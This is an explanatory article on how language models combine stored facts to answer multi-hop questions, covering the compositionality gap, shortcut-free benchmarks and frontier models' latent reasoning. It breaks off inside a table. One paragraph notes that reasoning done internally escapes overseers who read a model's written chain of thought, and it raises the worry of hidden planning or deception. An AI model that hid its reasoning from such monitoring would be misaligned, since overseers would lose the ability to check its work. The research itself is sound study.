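# Combining stored facts: how language models answer multi-hop questions with and without written reasoning

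## Stored facts, hops and what a composed question asks of a model

Multi-hop questions take more than one fact to answer. For example, answering "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" requires knowing that the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, has usually been trained on text containing both facts and gives each one correctly when asked for it alone. The same model may name the wrong element when it must answer immediately, but the right one when it can first write "Tesla died at 86". How often this happens depends a good deal on the model, the facts and how researchers run the test.

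### From a question to a token

A language model reads text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and generates new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B has 36, and the older GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token. One run through the layers is called a forward pass.

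Each layer has two parts. As Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe them, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (short for "multi-layer perceptron") processes information within a single position. Attention only looks backward, so a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Both add to it:

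state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Layers pass information to later layers through it, but it does no computing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays available unless a later layer removes it.

In a forward pass, layer 20 can use what layer 10 has computed, but layer 10 cannot use what layer 20 finds because it has already run. This limits serial depth, the number of computing steps the model can do one after another before it writes a token. Filler tokens, which have no useful content (a count from 1 to 300, for example), give the model more positions to compute on when placed before the answer. They do not raise the limit, because attention in each layer reads the other positions only as the layer below left them. By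 contrast, a token with useful content, such as "86", enters the next forward pass at the bottom of the stack once the model has written it, so every layer can use it. A looped transformer raises the limit more directly by sending its state through the same layers more than once before it writes a token.

### How a model recalls one fact

A stored fact is one that the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes. An in-context fact is in the prompt, where attention can retrieve it. Recalling a stored fact takes more steps. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example, a sentence about Michael Jordan that should end in "basketball". Attention carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where MLP layers combine the two names and retrieve the sport. Attention then carries the result to the end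 of the sentence.

The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 statements that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J. "Beats Music is owned by", for instance, continues with "Apple". They then disabled parts of each network and measured the damage. Their results fit a sequence of three steps:

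1. Early layers load the last token of the subject's name with many things the model associates with it. At "Joe Montana", GPT-J's internal state pointed to words such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".
2. The relation, here "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at that last token uses the relation to pull the one wanted attribute out of the subject's state.

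Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's hidden state by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Geva and colleagues found attention extracting the answer in 68% of GPT-2's cases, which leaves about a third unexplained.

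Both models are old, and findings from newer ones are more mixed. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites of recall in every language model it covers: early layers at the subject, and middle-to-late layers at the last token. The component responsible for recall in the early layers seems to vary by model. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), it is the MLPs in most GPT-type models and attention in most models of the Qwen family.

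The most detailed study of recent models is *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026). For 2,000 facts per model, they froze the subject's state at successive layers to find the earliest one at which the model could answer without processing the subject further. This was about layer 5 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, though some facts required processing up to layer 15 or 20. Retrieving a fact took several layers, which were often not adjacent. For about four in five facts, they also found a second, deeper route that gave the right answer when they forced the model to use it. They call the view that a fact is stored in one particular layer simplistic. It is not known whether a model ever uses the deeper routes without intervention.

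For composed questions, the timing of the lookups matters most. Early layers look up a subject that appears as a token in the prompt. In the Tesla question, the second subject, 86, does not appear in the prompt. The model computes it partway up the stack, after the early layers have run, so it has to look up element 86 in a later layer. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) conclude that in an ordinary transformer, whose layers all differ, the second lookup cannot reuse the computation of the first and needs its own copy of each fact. The deeper routes that Hochman and colleagues found may mean that later layers hold some of these copies.

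### Hops, bridges and kinds of question

A hop is one fact lookup in a chain. The Tesla question has two:

1. Tesla → age at death → 86
2. 86 → element with that atomic number → radon

It is therefore a two-hop question, one whose answer needs two facts, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. The 86 is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two hops. The term goes back at least to *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles. One example asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, and the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. A bridge entity can also be a number or a year. The hop count describes the question and may not match what the model does. A model that has not stored Tesla's age at death could still subtract his birth year, 1856, from the year he died, 1943. This would take two lookups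 and a subtraction (plus a check on the months), although it counts as one hop.

One way for a model to get to radon is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate steps before its answer. It recalls 86 from "Tesla" and "died" and writes it down. A later forward pass then finds "86" in the text and recalls radon from it. Each hop is then a single-fact question of the sort Geva and colleagues studied. Reasoning-trained models are models that developers have trained to write at length in this way before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out right).

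In latent composition, the model combines the facts inside the network and writes no intermediate step. Its answer starts with the first token of "radon", so the model has to represent the number 86 internally and then use it to look up the second fact. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as reasoning the model does "in its head". They traced one case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas.

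A right answer does not prove that either of these happened. The model may have used a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without combining the facts. Perhaps it memorised a link between Tesla's age at death and radon's atomic number from a trivia page in the training text, or perhaps it guessed. Tesla's age at death is a natural fact, a real-world fact learned in ordinary pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on a very large body of text). Nobody can search all that text for every possible link, so some researchers teach models synthetic facts, such as the age at death of a made-up inventor, whom no earlier text can connect with an element.

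Questions that combine facts come in four main shapes.

| Shape | Example | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died? | Find 86, then use it to find radon |
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | Find two birth years and pick the earlier |
| Intersection | Which actor appeared in both *Inception* and *Interstellar*? | Find two casts and the name they share |
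| Arithmetic | What is the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Tesla died? | Find 92 and 86 and add them to get 178 |

The comparison example is from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which also has mixed questions, where the model must find the directors of two films and then compare their dates of birth. The intersection example is from *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026), which sorts questions by whether the lookups can run in parallel. They can in a comparison, an intersection or the sum in the table, because the question names everything that needs looking up. In a chain, the second lookup has to wait for the first.

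Brehme and Jatowt write about systems that search documents, where the difference is easy to see. The baseline system that Yang and colleagues built for HotpotQA answered questions either from ten supplied paragraphs or from paragraphs it had to find in Wikipedia. Having to search cut its score on bridge questions from 59 to 30, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. On comparison questions, the score fell only from 55 to 51. Waiting also matters in a network that recalls facts from its weights, because every lookup that has to wait for an earlier one uses up layers.

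### The compositionality gap

If a model gets the Tesla question wrong, it may simply not know how old Tesla was. The compositionality gap sets such cases aside:

gap = P(composed answer wrong | every single fact answered correctly)

The bar means "given that". Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions and also asks for each fact separately. The model gives both facts correctly for 800 of the questions, and it answers 480 of those two-hop questions correctly. It misses the other 320, so the gap is 320 divided by 800, or 40%.

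Plain accuracy also depends on how many of the facts a model knows. If the model also misses all 200 questions where it lacks a fact, its accuracy is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. Suppose a second model knows both facts for only 400 questions, and answers 340 of those correctly and no others. Its accuracy is lower, at 34%, but its gap is only 15% because it is far better at combining the facts it knows. Accuracy is even harder to interpret for longer chains. A model that knows each fact with probability 90%, independently of the others, has all the facts it needs for 81% of two-hop questions but only 66% of four-hop questions, so its accuracy would fall with length even if it never failed to combine facts it knew.

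*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) credits the term to Ofir Press and colleagues, who documented the gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, and confirms that newer models still have one. Studies sometimes divide by different numbers, which can make their figures look further apart than they are. The 320 failures in the example are 40% of the questions with both facts known but 32% of all questions, and a loosely worded definition can fit either percentage. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for stored facts by dropping every chain that contains a fact the model gets wrong when asked about it alone, so the gap is exactly one minus the accuracy on the remaining chains.

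A model can also meet the condition "every single fact answered correctly" without reliably knowing the facts. One right answer may be luck, or may depend on how the researcher phrased the question, and *Composition Collapse* (2026) finds this weakness in the usual measurements. If the model had guessed a fact correctly in 50 of the 800 cases and missed the composed question in all 50, removing those cases would reduce the gap to 270 out of 750, or 36%. Shortcuts instead make the gap look too small, because they let the model answer a composed question correctly without combining the facts.

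Chance level can do more damage than either. A model that knows every single fact and never combines any will still get half of all yes-or-no questions right, and its gap will be 50%. Asked to name one of the 118 elements, the same model guessing evenly would show a gap of about 99%. If a model truly combines the facts in a share *p* of cases and guesses in the rest with success rate *c*, its accuracy on questions with known facts is

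*A* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*, so that *p* = (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

The model in the example has *A* = 60%. It combines facts in only 20% of cases if the chance level is 50%, but in 58% if the chance level is 5%. The correction is rough because models do not guess evenly. If a third of the correct answers in a test are "United States", a model that always gives that answer scores 33%, however many countries there are. *c* should therefore be the success rate of the best such blind guess.

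### Why researchers study it

One reason is to learn what pretraining gives a model beyond a large collection of separate facts. Zhang and Chen train their models on an invented world with two halves, each with 500 entities and ten facts about each entity. That makes 5,000 facts per half and 50,000 two-hop chains, and a third hop would make 500,000 chains. A model that can combine facts needs to store only the 5,000, or twice that if later layers must hold a second copy, while a model that can't would have to memorise every conclusion separately. Some evidence suggests that learning the facts isn't enough to give a model this ability. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that their models could answer new composed questions about people who had appeared in composed contexts during pretraining, but never about people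 who had not, even when the models had memorised the single facts.

The answer also bears on whether correcting one fact changes the other answers that depend on it. Developers sometimes edit a single fact in a finished model instead of retraining it. If someone changed Tesla's age at death to 79, a model that combines facts should then answer the Tesla question with gold, element 79, while one that had memorised a link between Tesla and radon would still output radon. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, argue that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing the basic facts will never be enough. Detkov and colleagues describe a model that learns who the new president is and already stores whom that person married, but cannot name the president's spouse.

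Multi-hop questions also test how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Someone who checks a model's work by reading its written reasoning can catch a wrong age for Tesla only if the model writes the age down. The more steps a model can take internally, the less of its reasoning such a reader can count on seeing. Trivia chains are a narrow test of this, and it is unclear how the number of facts a model can combine without writing them down relates to the planning or deception that an overseer would worry about. Their advantage is that the researcher knows every step a correct answer requires and can check each one separately.

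## How often models know both facts and miss the composed question

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues published the first measurements of the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models in several sizes. Their questions paired individually common facts that seldom appear together, so that a model could not answer by remembering a sentence from its training text.

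### Celebrities and calling codes

One such question asks for the calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. Many web pages say she was born in Mexico, and many give Mexico's calling code as 52, but a page about Kahlo is unlikely to mention calling codes. The dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,600 two-hop questions, according to *LLM Guided Inductive Inference for Solving Compositional Problems* (2023). Most start from a birthplace. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein reused 6,547 questions in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024). These are of 14 types, each asking for something about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its calling code or currency. The bridge entities are 117 countries.

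Larger GPT-3 models did better on both the single facts and the composed questions, but accuracy on the single facts rose faster. The share of composed questions that models missed despite knowing both facts stayed near 40%. Press and colleagues also found that a model composed two facts more often when it gave both correct single answers a high probability. Some of the misses therefore come from facts that the models could produce but gave a lower probability.

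Pairing unrelated facts makes it unlikely that a model has memorised a link between them, but does less to prevent guessing. A model with no training data about a celebrity may still guess the United States and answer "dollar". To narrow the gap, Press and colleagues proposed self-ask prompting, in which the model writes out and answers the single questions before answering the composed one.

### Right answers with wrong parts

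A model can also answer the composed question correctly but miss one of its parts. *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) looked for both kinds of failure in two systems: UnifiedQA, which answers from its weights, and RAG, which reads passages. The researchers gave RAG passages that contained the answers, mixed with others that did not. They trained both systems on single and composed questions from the ComplexWebQuestions collection, then tested them on about 3,500 new questions, asking each one whole and in two parts.

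| Parts answered correctly | Composed question right: UnifiedQA | Composed question right: RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 88% |
| Only the second | 46% | 75% |
| Only the first | 8% | 15% |
| Neither | 4% | 20% |

The gap is thus 15% for UnifiedQA and 12% for RAG, far below GPT-3's 40%. Training on composed questions probably explains much of the difference. When Jiang and colleagues trained UnifiedQA on single questions only, it answered those as well as before, but its accuracy on composed questions fell from 33% to 17%. RAG's fell from 60% to 34%. Joining two single questions into one training example raised these figures to 26% and 54%.

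Conversely, UnifiedQA got at least one part wrong, usually the first, in nearly half of the composed questions it answered correctly. For RAG the share was about 40%. One system answered "Indianapolis Colts" when asked which team won the 2006 NFC championship in American football, though the winner was the Seattle Seahawks. When asked for the stadium of the team that won that championship, it correctly named CenturyLink Field, where the Seahawks played.

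Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) had already seen this in three older systems that read Wikipedia paragraphs. When these systems answered a full question correctly, they still got at least one of its parts wrong 50% to 60% of the time. More lenient marking, which accepts "City of Angels" for "City of Angels (film)", lowers the range to between 38% and 49%. Tang and colleagues attribute many of the cases to word matching. For example, a system can answer a question about the year Guns N' Roses promoted a certain film by picking the one date near "Guns N' Roses" in the text, without identifying the film.

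Even when a model knows both facts, a right composed answer is therefore weak evidence that it combined them, because it may have used the same shortcuts. On chain questions alone, UnifiedQA was right 89% of the time when it knew both parts and 61% of the time when it knew only the second. If shortcuts succeed equally often in both situations, correcting for guessing implies that UnifiedQA combined the facts in (0.89 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 72%, of the cases where it knew both. For RAG, the two figures are 89% and 92%. Knowing the first part made no visible difference, perhaps because the supplied passages already contained the final answer.

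But a reverse failure does not always mean that the system took a shortcut. Some first questions in ComplexWebQuestions have several answers, and Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as right only if it was complete. When asked who led France in 2012, one system answered Nicolas Sarkozy but left out François Hollande, who took over that May. They marked the reply wrong, although the composed question required only Sarkozy.

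In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), Meng, Mohammed and Monz give stronger evidence that the single-fact question can be the faulty part of the test. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B two documents per question and discarded every question that models could answer without both. Among the full questions Gemma answered correctly with everything in English, it got only the first part wrong 7% of the time when asked the parts separately. This rose to 33% for Chinese questions with documents in other languages. They then deleted words from the documents and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. When Gemma had failed to name the bridge entity, the document containing it still accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. Gemma was apparently using information that it could not state when asked directly.

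### The gap in newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks. Nine are chains of stored facts, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The rest include arithmetic, spelling words backwards, and finding a word's opposite and translating it. For Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the gap ran from 20% on the easiest task to 100% on the hardest. Across tasks, how often the model knew both hops did not correlate with how often it got the composed answer right.

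They compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning-trained DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Only two of the four tasks are chains of stored facts. The other two are giving opposites in Spanish and adding 100 to a number and doubling it, so the averages only roughly indicate the gap on factual questions. The reasoning-trained models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their smaller gaps are weak evidence of how well they combine facts without written reasoning.

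The form of the prompt matters as well. Khandelwal and Pavlick showed each model ten worked examples, such as "Heartbreak Hotel" followed by "1935", without explaining what linked them. The model had to work out that the task was to give the birth year of the song's artist before it could combine anything. When the researchers added an instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Some of the failures in the table are therefore probably failures to recognise the task. (Some of the successes are also ambiguous, because the network showed no trace of the bridge entity on the way to the answer.)

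In Detkov and colleagues' tests of October 2026, models still failed to compose 36% to 63% of purely factual two-hop chains from memory.

### What counts as knowing a fact

All these figures depend on how a study tests whether the model knows each single fact, and most studies ask just one question, once. *Composition Collapse* also requires the model to answer correctly across several rewordings. This removed between 15% and 44% of the cases that the usual test would have accepted, and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge of the single facts therefore explains a modest part of the gap in these models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the failures remain under the stricter test. The questions are all about dates and the order of events, so the results may differ for other kinds of fact.

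Grading also introduces some error. The same researchers examined 251 failures and found that 28% were format or scoring problems in which the model's reasoning was largely correct.

The wording of the composed question also changes which chains a model gets right. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 easy chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but composed only a little over half of the chains. With a second wording, Qwen3-1.7B went from 12 right to 14, which cut its gap from 40% to 30%. Gemma-3-1B got 11 right with each wording, but only nine chains were right with both.

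A typical mistake was to give the bridge entity as the answer, for instance "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The model evidently made the first lookup here, but it may have failed at the second or misread the question. The gap doesn't distinguish between these errors because it counts all wrong answers the same way.

Some published figures resemble the gap but are calculated with a different denominator, so they can't be compared directly with Press and colleagues' 40%. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that, for 25% of all questions, Meta's Llama 2 answered both parts correctly but got the composed question wrong. Meng and colleagues report that the same kind of failure accounts for up to 18% of all wrong answers.

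### Does a constant gap mean that scale does not help?

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites the GPT-3 result for the claim that scale alone does not solve the problem of combining facts. The result is often read as showing that larger models are no better at combining facts, but even a perfectly constant gap would not support that stronger claim.

Accuracy on composed questions also depends on how many facts a model knows. A small and a large model might both have a gap of 40%, meaning that they miss 40% of the composed questions for which they know both facts. If the large model knows both facts for twice as many questions, it answers twice as many by combining them.

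A constant gap can also hide real improvement, because each model is scored on a different set of questions. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 300 well-known questions and answers 180 of the composed questions. A large model knows the same 300 and another 300 about more obscure people:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known questions composed | 180 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
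| Obscure questions composed | none enter the test | 120 of 300 |
| Total | 180 of 300 | 360 of 600 |
| Gap | 40% | 40% |

On the questions whose facts both models know, the gap has halved, from 40% to 20%. The overall figure stays at 40% because the large model is also tested on harder questions, whose facts only it knows. Press and colleagues' finding about confidence makes this plausible for GPT-3, but doesn't show that it happened. The model composes facts less often when it is less sure of them, and it is probably less sure of obscure facts. A fairer comparison would score every model only on questions whose facts they all know.

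In newer models, the gap narrows with size. It fell by 33 percentage points from the smallest to the largest Llama 3 and by 25 points in OLMo 2, although each increase in size helped less than the one before. Khandelwal and Pavlick found no improvement between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 405-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, but those two models also differ in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and acknowledges that performance may improve with scale. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that more recent frontier models can answer some questions that chain three facts without written reasoning.

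Training can also change the gap without a change in size, as it did for Jiang and colleagues' two systems. *Composition Collapse* compares three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with similar knowledge of the facts. When asked which of two events came first, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct missed 12% and DeepHermes-3 missed 47%. Each figure rests on only 17 to 25 questions, and the models could write a few sentences before answering. Still, such a wide spread among models of similar size makes a trend across sizes hard to interpret unless the models also had the same kind of training.

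## Tests that rule out shortcuts

The compositionality gap counts every right answer as a success, however the model reached it. Consider the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to combine two facts: Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Games. But it could also guess the United States without knowing her birth year, because many texts mention both her and the country, and because the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) introduced SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a test designed to exclude such questions.

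### How a model can skip the bridge

A memorised link connects the first entity directly to the answer. Asked where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters, a model should go from Fanta to Coca-Cola and then to Atlanta, but it may simply have learned that Fanta and Atlanta go together. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, took 3,000 questions with two to four hops and counted how often the first entity and the answer appear together in English Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once. Twitter and the United States, from a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, did so 35,435 times. Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, from a question about the head of state of Rivers's country, never did. (The count for Fanta and Atlanta, 25,834, seems high for a soft drink and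 may include words such as "Fantasy".)

If two entities appear together in the training text, a model could have memorised a link between them, but it may not have. To test whether models use such links, Ju and colleagues edited single facts in two older models, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, and checked whether the answers to multi-hop questions changed to match. They attributed about 20% of the failures to shortcuts, and the entities in these cases usually appeared together more often. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, though, because an edit may correct its answer to a direct question about the fact without reaching every place from which it retrieves that fact.

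Models get other answers right by guessing from the relations in the question. A model asked for the capital of someone's country of citizenship can answer "Washington, D.C." without recognising the person, which is correct for every American. Such guesses work because a few entities dominate the text that models learn from. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo 2 13B, an open model. A small group, including the United States and France, appears very often, and most of the others appear far less.

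A common description can also work as a name. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* gives the example "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?", which nominally takes two hops, through Andrew Johnson. Writers introduce presidents by number so often that a model can probably treat "17th US president" as another name for Johnson, much as its early layers combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person. It then only has to look up his date of birth. Whether this counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of definition, since the model does identify the bridge entity.

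### How SOCRATES selects and scores its questions

SOCRATES deals with memorised links and guesses in several steps:

1. Yang and colleagues chose relations and facts for which the first entity and the answer were unlikely to meet in text. They then searched public training corpora and dropped any question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. The public corpora stand in for the training data of models whose developers do not release it.
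2. They removed partial matches, where a name in the question gives away the answer. The tasks used by Khandelwal and Pavlick contain a clear case. Asked for the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard, a model should answer "Toyota", which is also the name of a Japanese city.
3. They removed questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. This check comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model completed either one with "Yoko Ono", they dropped the question for that model.
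4. They asked for each fact separately and scored the model only on questions for which it knew both.

The result is the model's latent composability:

latent composability = composed questions answered correctly without written steps / remaining questions with both facts known

This is one minus the compositionality gap, measured on the filtered questions.

The third step can matter a lot even when it drops relatively few questions. Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 questions and dropped between 10% and 14% of them, depending on the model. The model had answered each dropped question correctly from an incomplete prompt and would probably have answered most of them correctly from the full one, so they could make up a large share of its apparent successes.

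### Results for the models of 2024

The best models had a latent composability of about 80% when the bridge entity was a country and about 5% when it was a year. The corresponding gaps were about 20% and 95%.

Because these results are so far apart, an overall score mostly reflects the mix of questions. A test with equal numbers of year and country questions would give about 43%, and one with nine year questions for every country question would give 12.5%. Neither score would show how well the model does on a particular kind of chain.

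Yang and colleagues found that larger models did only slightly better. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports a greater benefit from size, but that test used Biran and colleagues' questions and controlled for only some shortcuts, so part of the improvement may come from memorised answers.

On SOCRATES, models did far better when they could write out the intermediate answer first, so missing knowledge or misread questions probably don't explain most of the failures without written reasoning.

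Latent composability also rose during pretraining. The score excludes questions that rely on facts the model hasn't learned, so the model either became better at combining facts or stored the same facts more strongly. Either way, the ability came from ordinary training on text, without specific training on two-hop questions.

### Why countries work better than years

The best-supported explanation is that models get more practice at using countries as bridge entities. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented facts and some of the two-hop questions they make possible. It learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had already been the second hop of a question in training. The first fact could be one that the model had seen only on its own.

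There are only about 200 countries, and people often mention a country's capital, language or currency when writing about someone from there, so each of these facts has probably served as a second hop many times. Writers have much less reason to connect a person's year of birth to the host of that year's Olympics.

So far, the evidence for this explanation comes from small models trained on invented data. Karmim and colleagues, whose models also needed training examples with people in composed contexts, note that nobody can diagnose the cause in commercial models while their training data is secret. They also leave open whether related facts that happen to appear together in a long text could provide the same training.

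Timing inside the network may also matter. In Biran and colleagues' tests, when Llama 3 8B answered a composed question incorrectly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 12 on average, compared with layer 9 when it answered correctly. If a model retrieves birth years later than countries, it has fewer layers left for the second lookup. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Yang and colleagues found that models represent the bridge entity internally more often on the kinds of question they compose well, which fits both the timing explanation and the practice explanation.

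Countries may be easier to infer than years of birth. A model could guess Japan from the name Hiroshi Tanaka even if it has seen no text about him in training, whereas few names reveal a year of birth. The same guess would let the model pass the single-fact question, and the filters would miss it because it depends on the name. The model would still have to look up the second fact, but that is only half of what the test is meant to measure. Comparing people whose names suggest a country with people whose names don't would show how much such guesses affect the results.

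None of these explanations makes numbers impossible as bridge entities, and in 2026 newer models did answer many chains that run through one.

### What the filters miss and what they discard

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data. Public corpora overlap with it to an unknown extent and may lack licensed books or private collections. A search for names can also miss texts that use a nickname or another language. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes filtering on this scale as too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorisation, and trains models on synthetic facts instead.

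A search of documents has an advantage over tests of the model's behaviour because it can find documents that state both facts. Karmim and colleagues object that Biran and colleagues' filter does not control for whether a model saw both facts together in training. SOCRATES drops a question if any document in the corpora searched names both the first entity and the answer, as a document that states both facts normally will.

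The opposite objection is that the filter is too strict. Two names can share a document without the model learning any link between them, and dropping the question may discard a real case of composition. How much this distorts the result depends on the discarded questions. Suppose a model knows both facts for 500 questions:

| | Answered correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First entity and answer share a document | 210 of 300 | 70% |
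| They never share a document | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| All questions | 270 of 500 | 54% |

The score on the filtered test is 30%. Across all 500 cases, the model combined facts in 12% (60 cases) if all 210 right answers in the first row came from shortcuts, and in 54% if none did. The filtered score is correct for the whole set only if the model combines facts equally often in both groups. It may well do so more often on the discarded questions, which tend to involve famous people and places, because models recall facts about these more reliably. Latent composability is therefore best treated as a measure for entities that rarely appear together, and it could underestimate how often a model combines facts about familiar ones.

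A model may also answer the same question both by recalling a memorised answer and by combining facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) suggests that small models learn memorised two-hop answers alongside a general method for composing. When the researchers changed the training data to favour memorising two-hop answers over learning the single facts, the models could not answer any new two-hop questions. If larger models also learn both, finding a memorised link does not show that the model cannot compose.

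Looking inside the network could help to distinguish shortcuts from combining facts, but the evidence conflicts. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, models form a representation of the bridge entity when they combine facts, but bypass it on questions prone to shortcuts. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 could give the birth year of a film's director with no readable trace of the director inside the network. Across their tasks, such traces were only weakly related to accuracy. A missing trace may mean that the model took a shortcut or that the method failed to detect the bridge entity.

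### Filters that need no training data

More recent tests don't require searching the training data. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a multilingual dataset that pairs every two-hop question with a version missing the first entity, such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of?" Anyone can use these incomplete questions to check whether a closed model is guessing.

Detkov and colleagues instead rely on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They drop a chain if Wikidata directly links two of its entities that are not neighbours in the chain, or if a later entity appears in the name of an earlier one, as with Toyota. Some of the successes they report may still come from shortcuts. Two entities can appear together in thousands of texts without being directly linked in Wikidata, and neither rule removes answers that are easy to guess.

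*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions that make shortcuts unlikely. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Few people have had reason to connect rubidium with the 1937 winner, so a memorised link is unlikely, even without searching the training data to check. Each question template also has many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The same limit applies to the intermediate values. This design limits variety, since the dataset uses only a moderate number of templates and most of its chains have a number as an intermediate step.

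## How many facts frontier models can chain without writing

The rubidium question comes from a test that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published in January 2026 in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. He asked models questions that chain two, three or four stored facts and required them to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best model he tried, got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. No model did much better than guessing on four hops. (GPT-6 Astra, a looped transformer released later in 2026, can answer some longer chains.)

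### Chains built from numbers

A program wrote the questions from templates, starting with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The program then uses that number to select an item from an ordered list, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Other templates ask for a state's motto, flower or number of counties, or for the day or year an award winner was born. If the answer is another number, the program can use it to select from a list again.

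| Hops | What the question asks for | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The element whose atomic number is Colorado's number of House seats | Colorado → 8 → oxygen |
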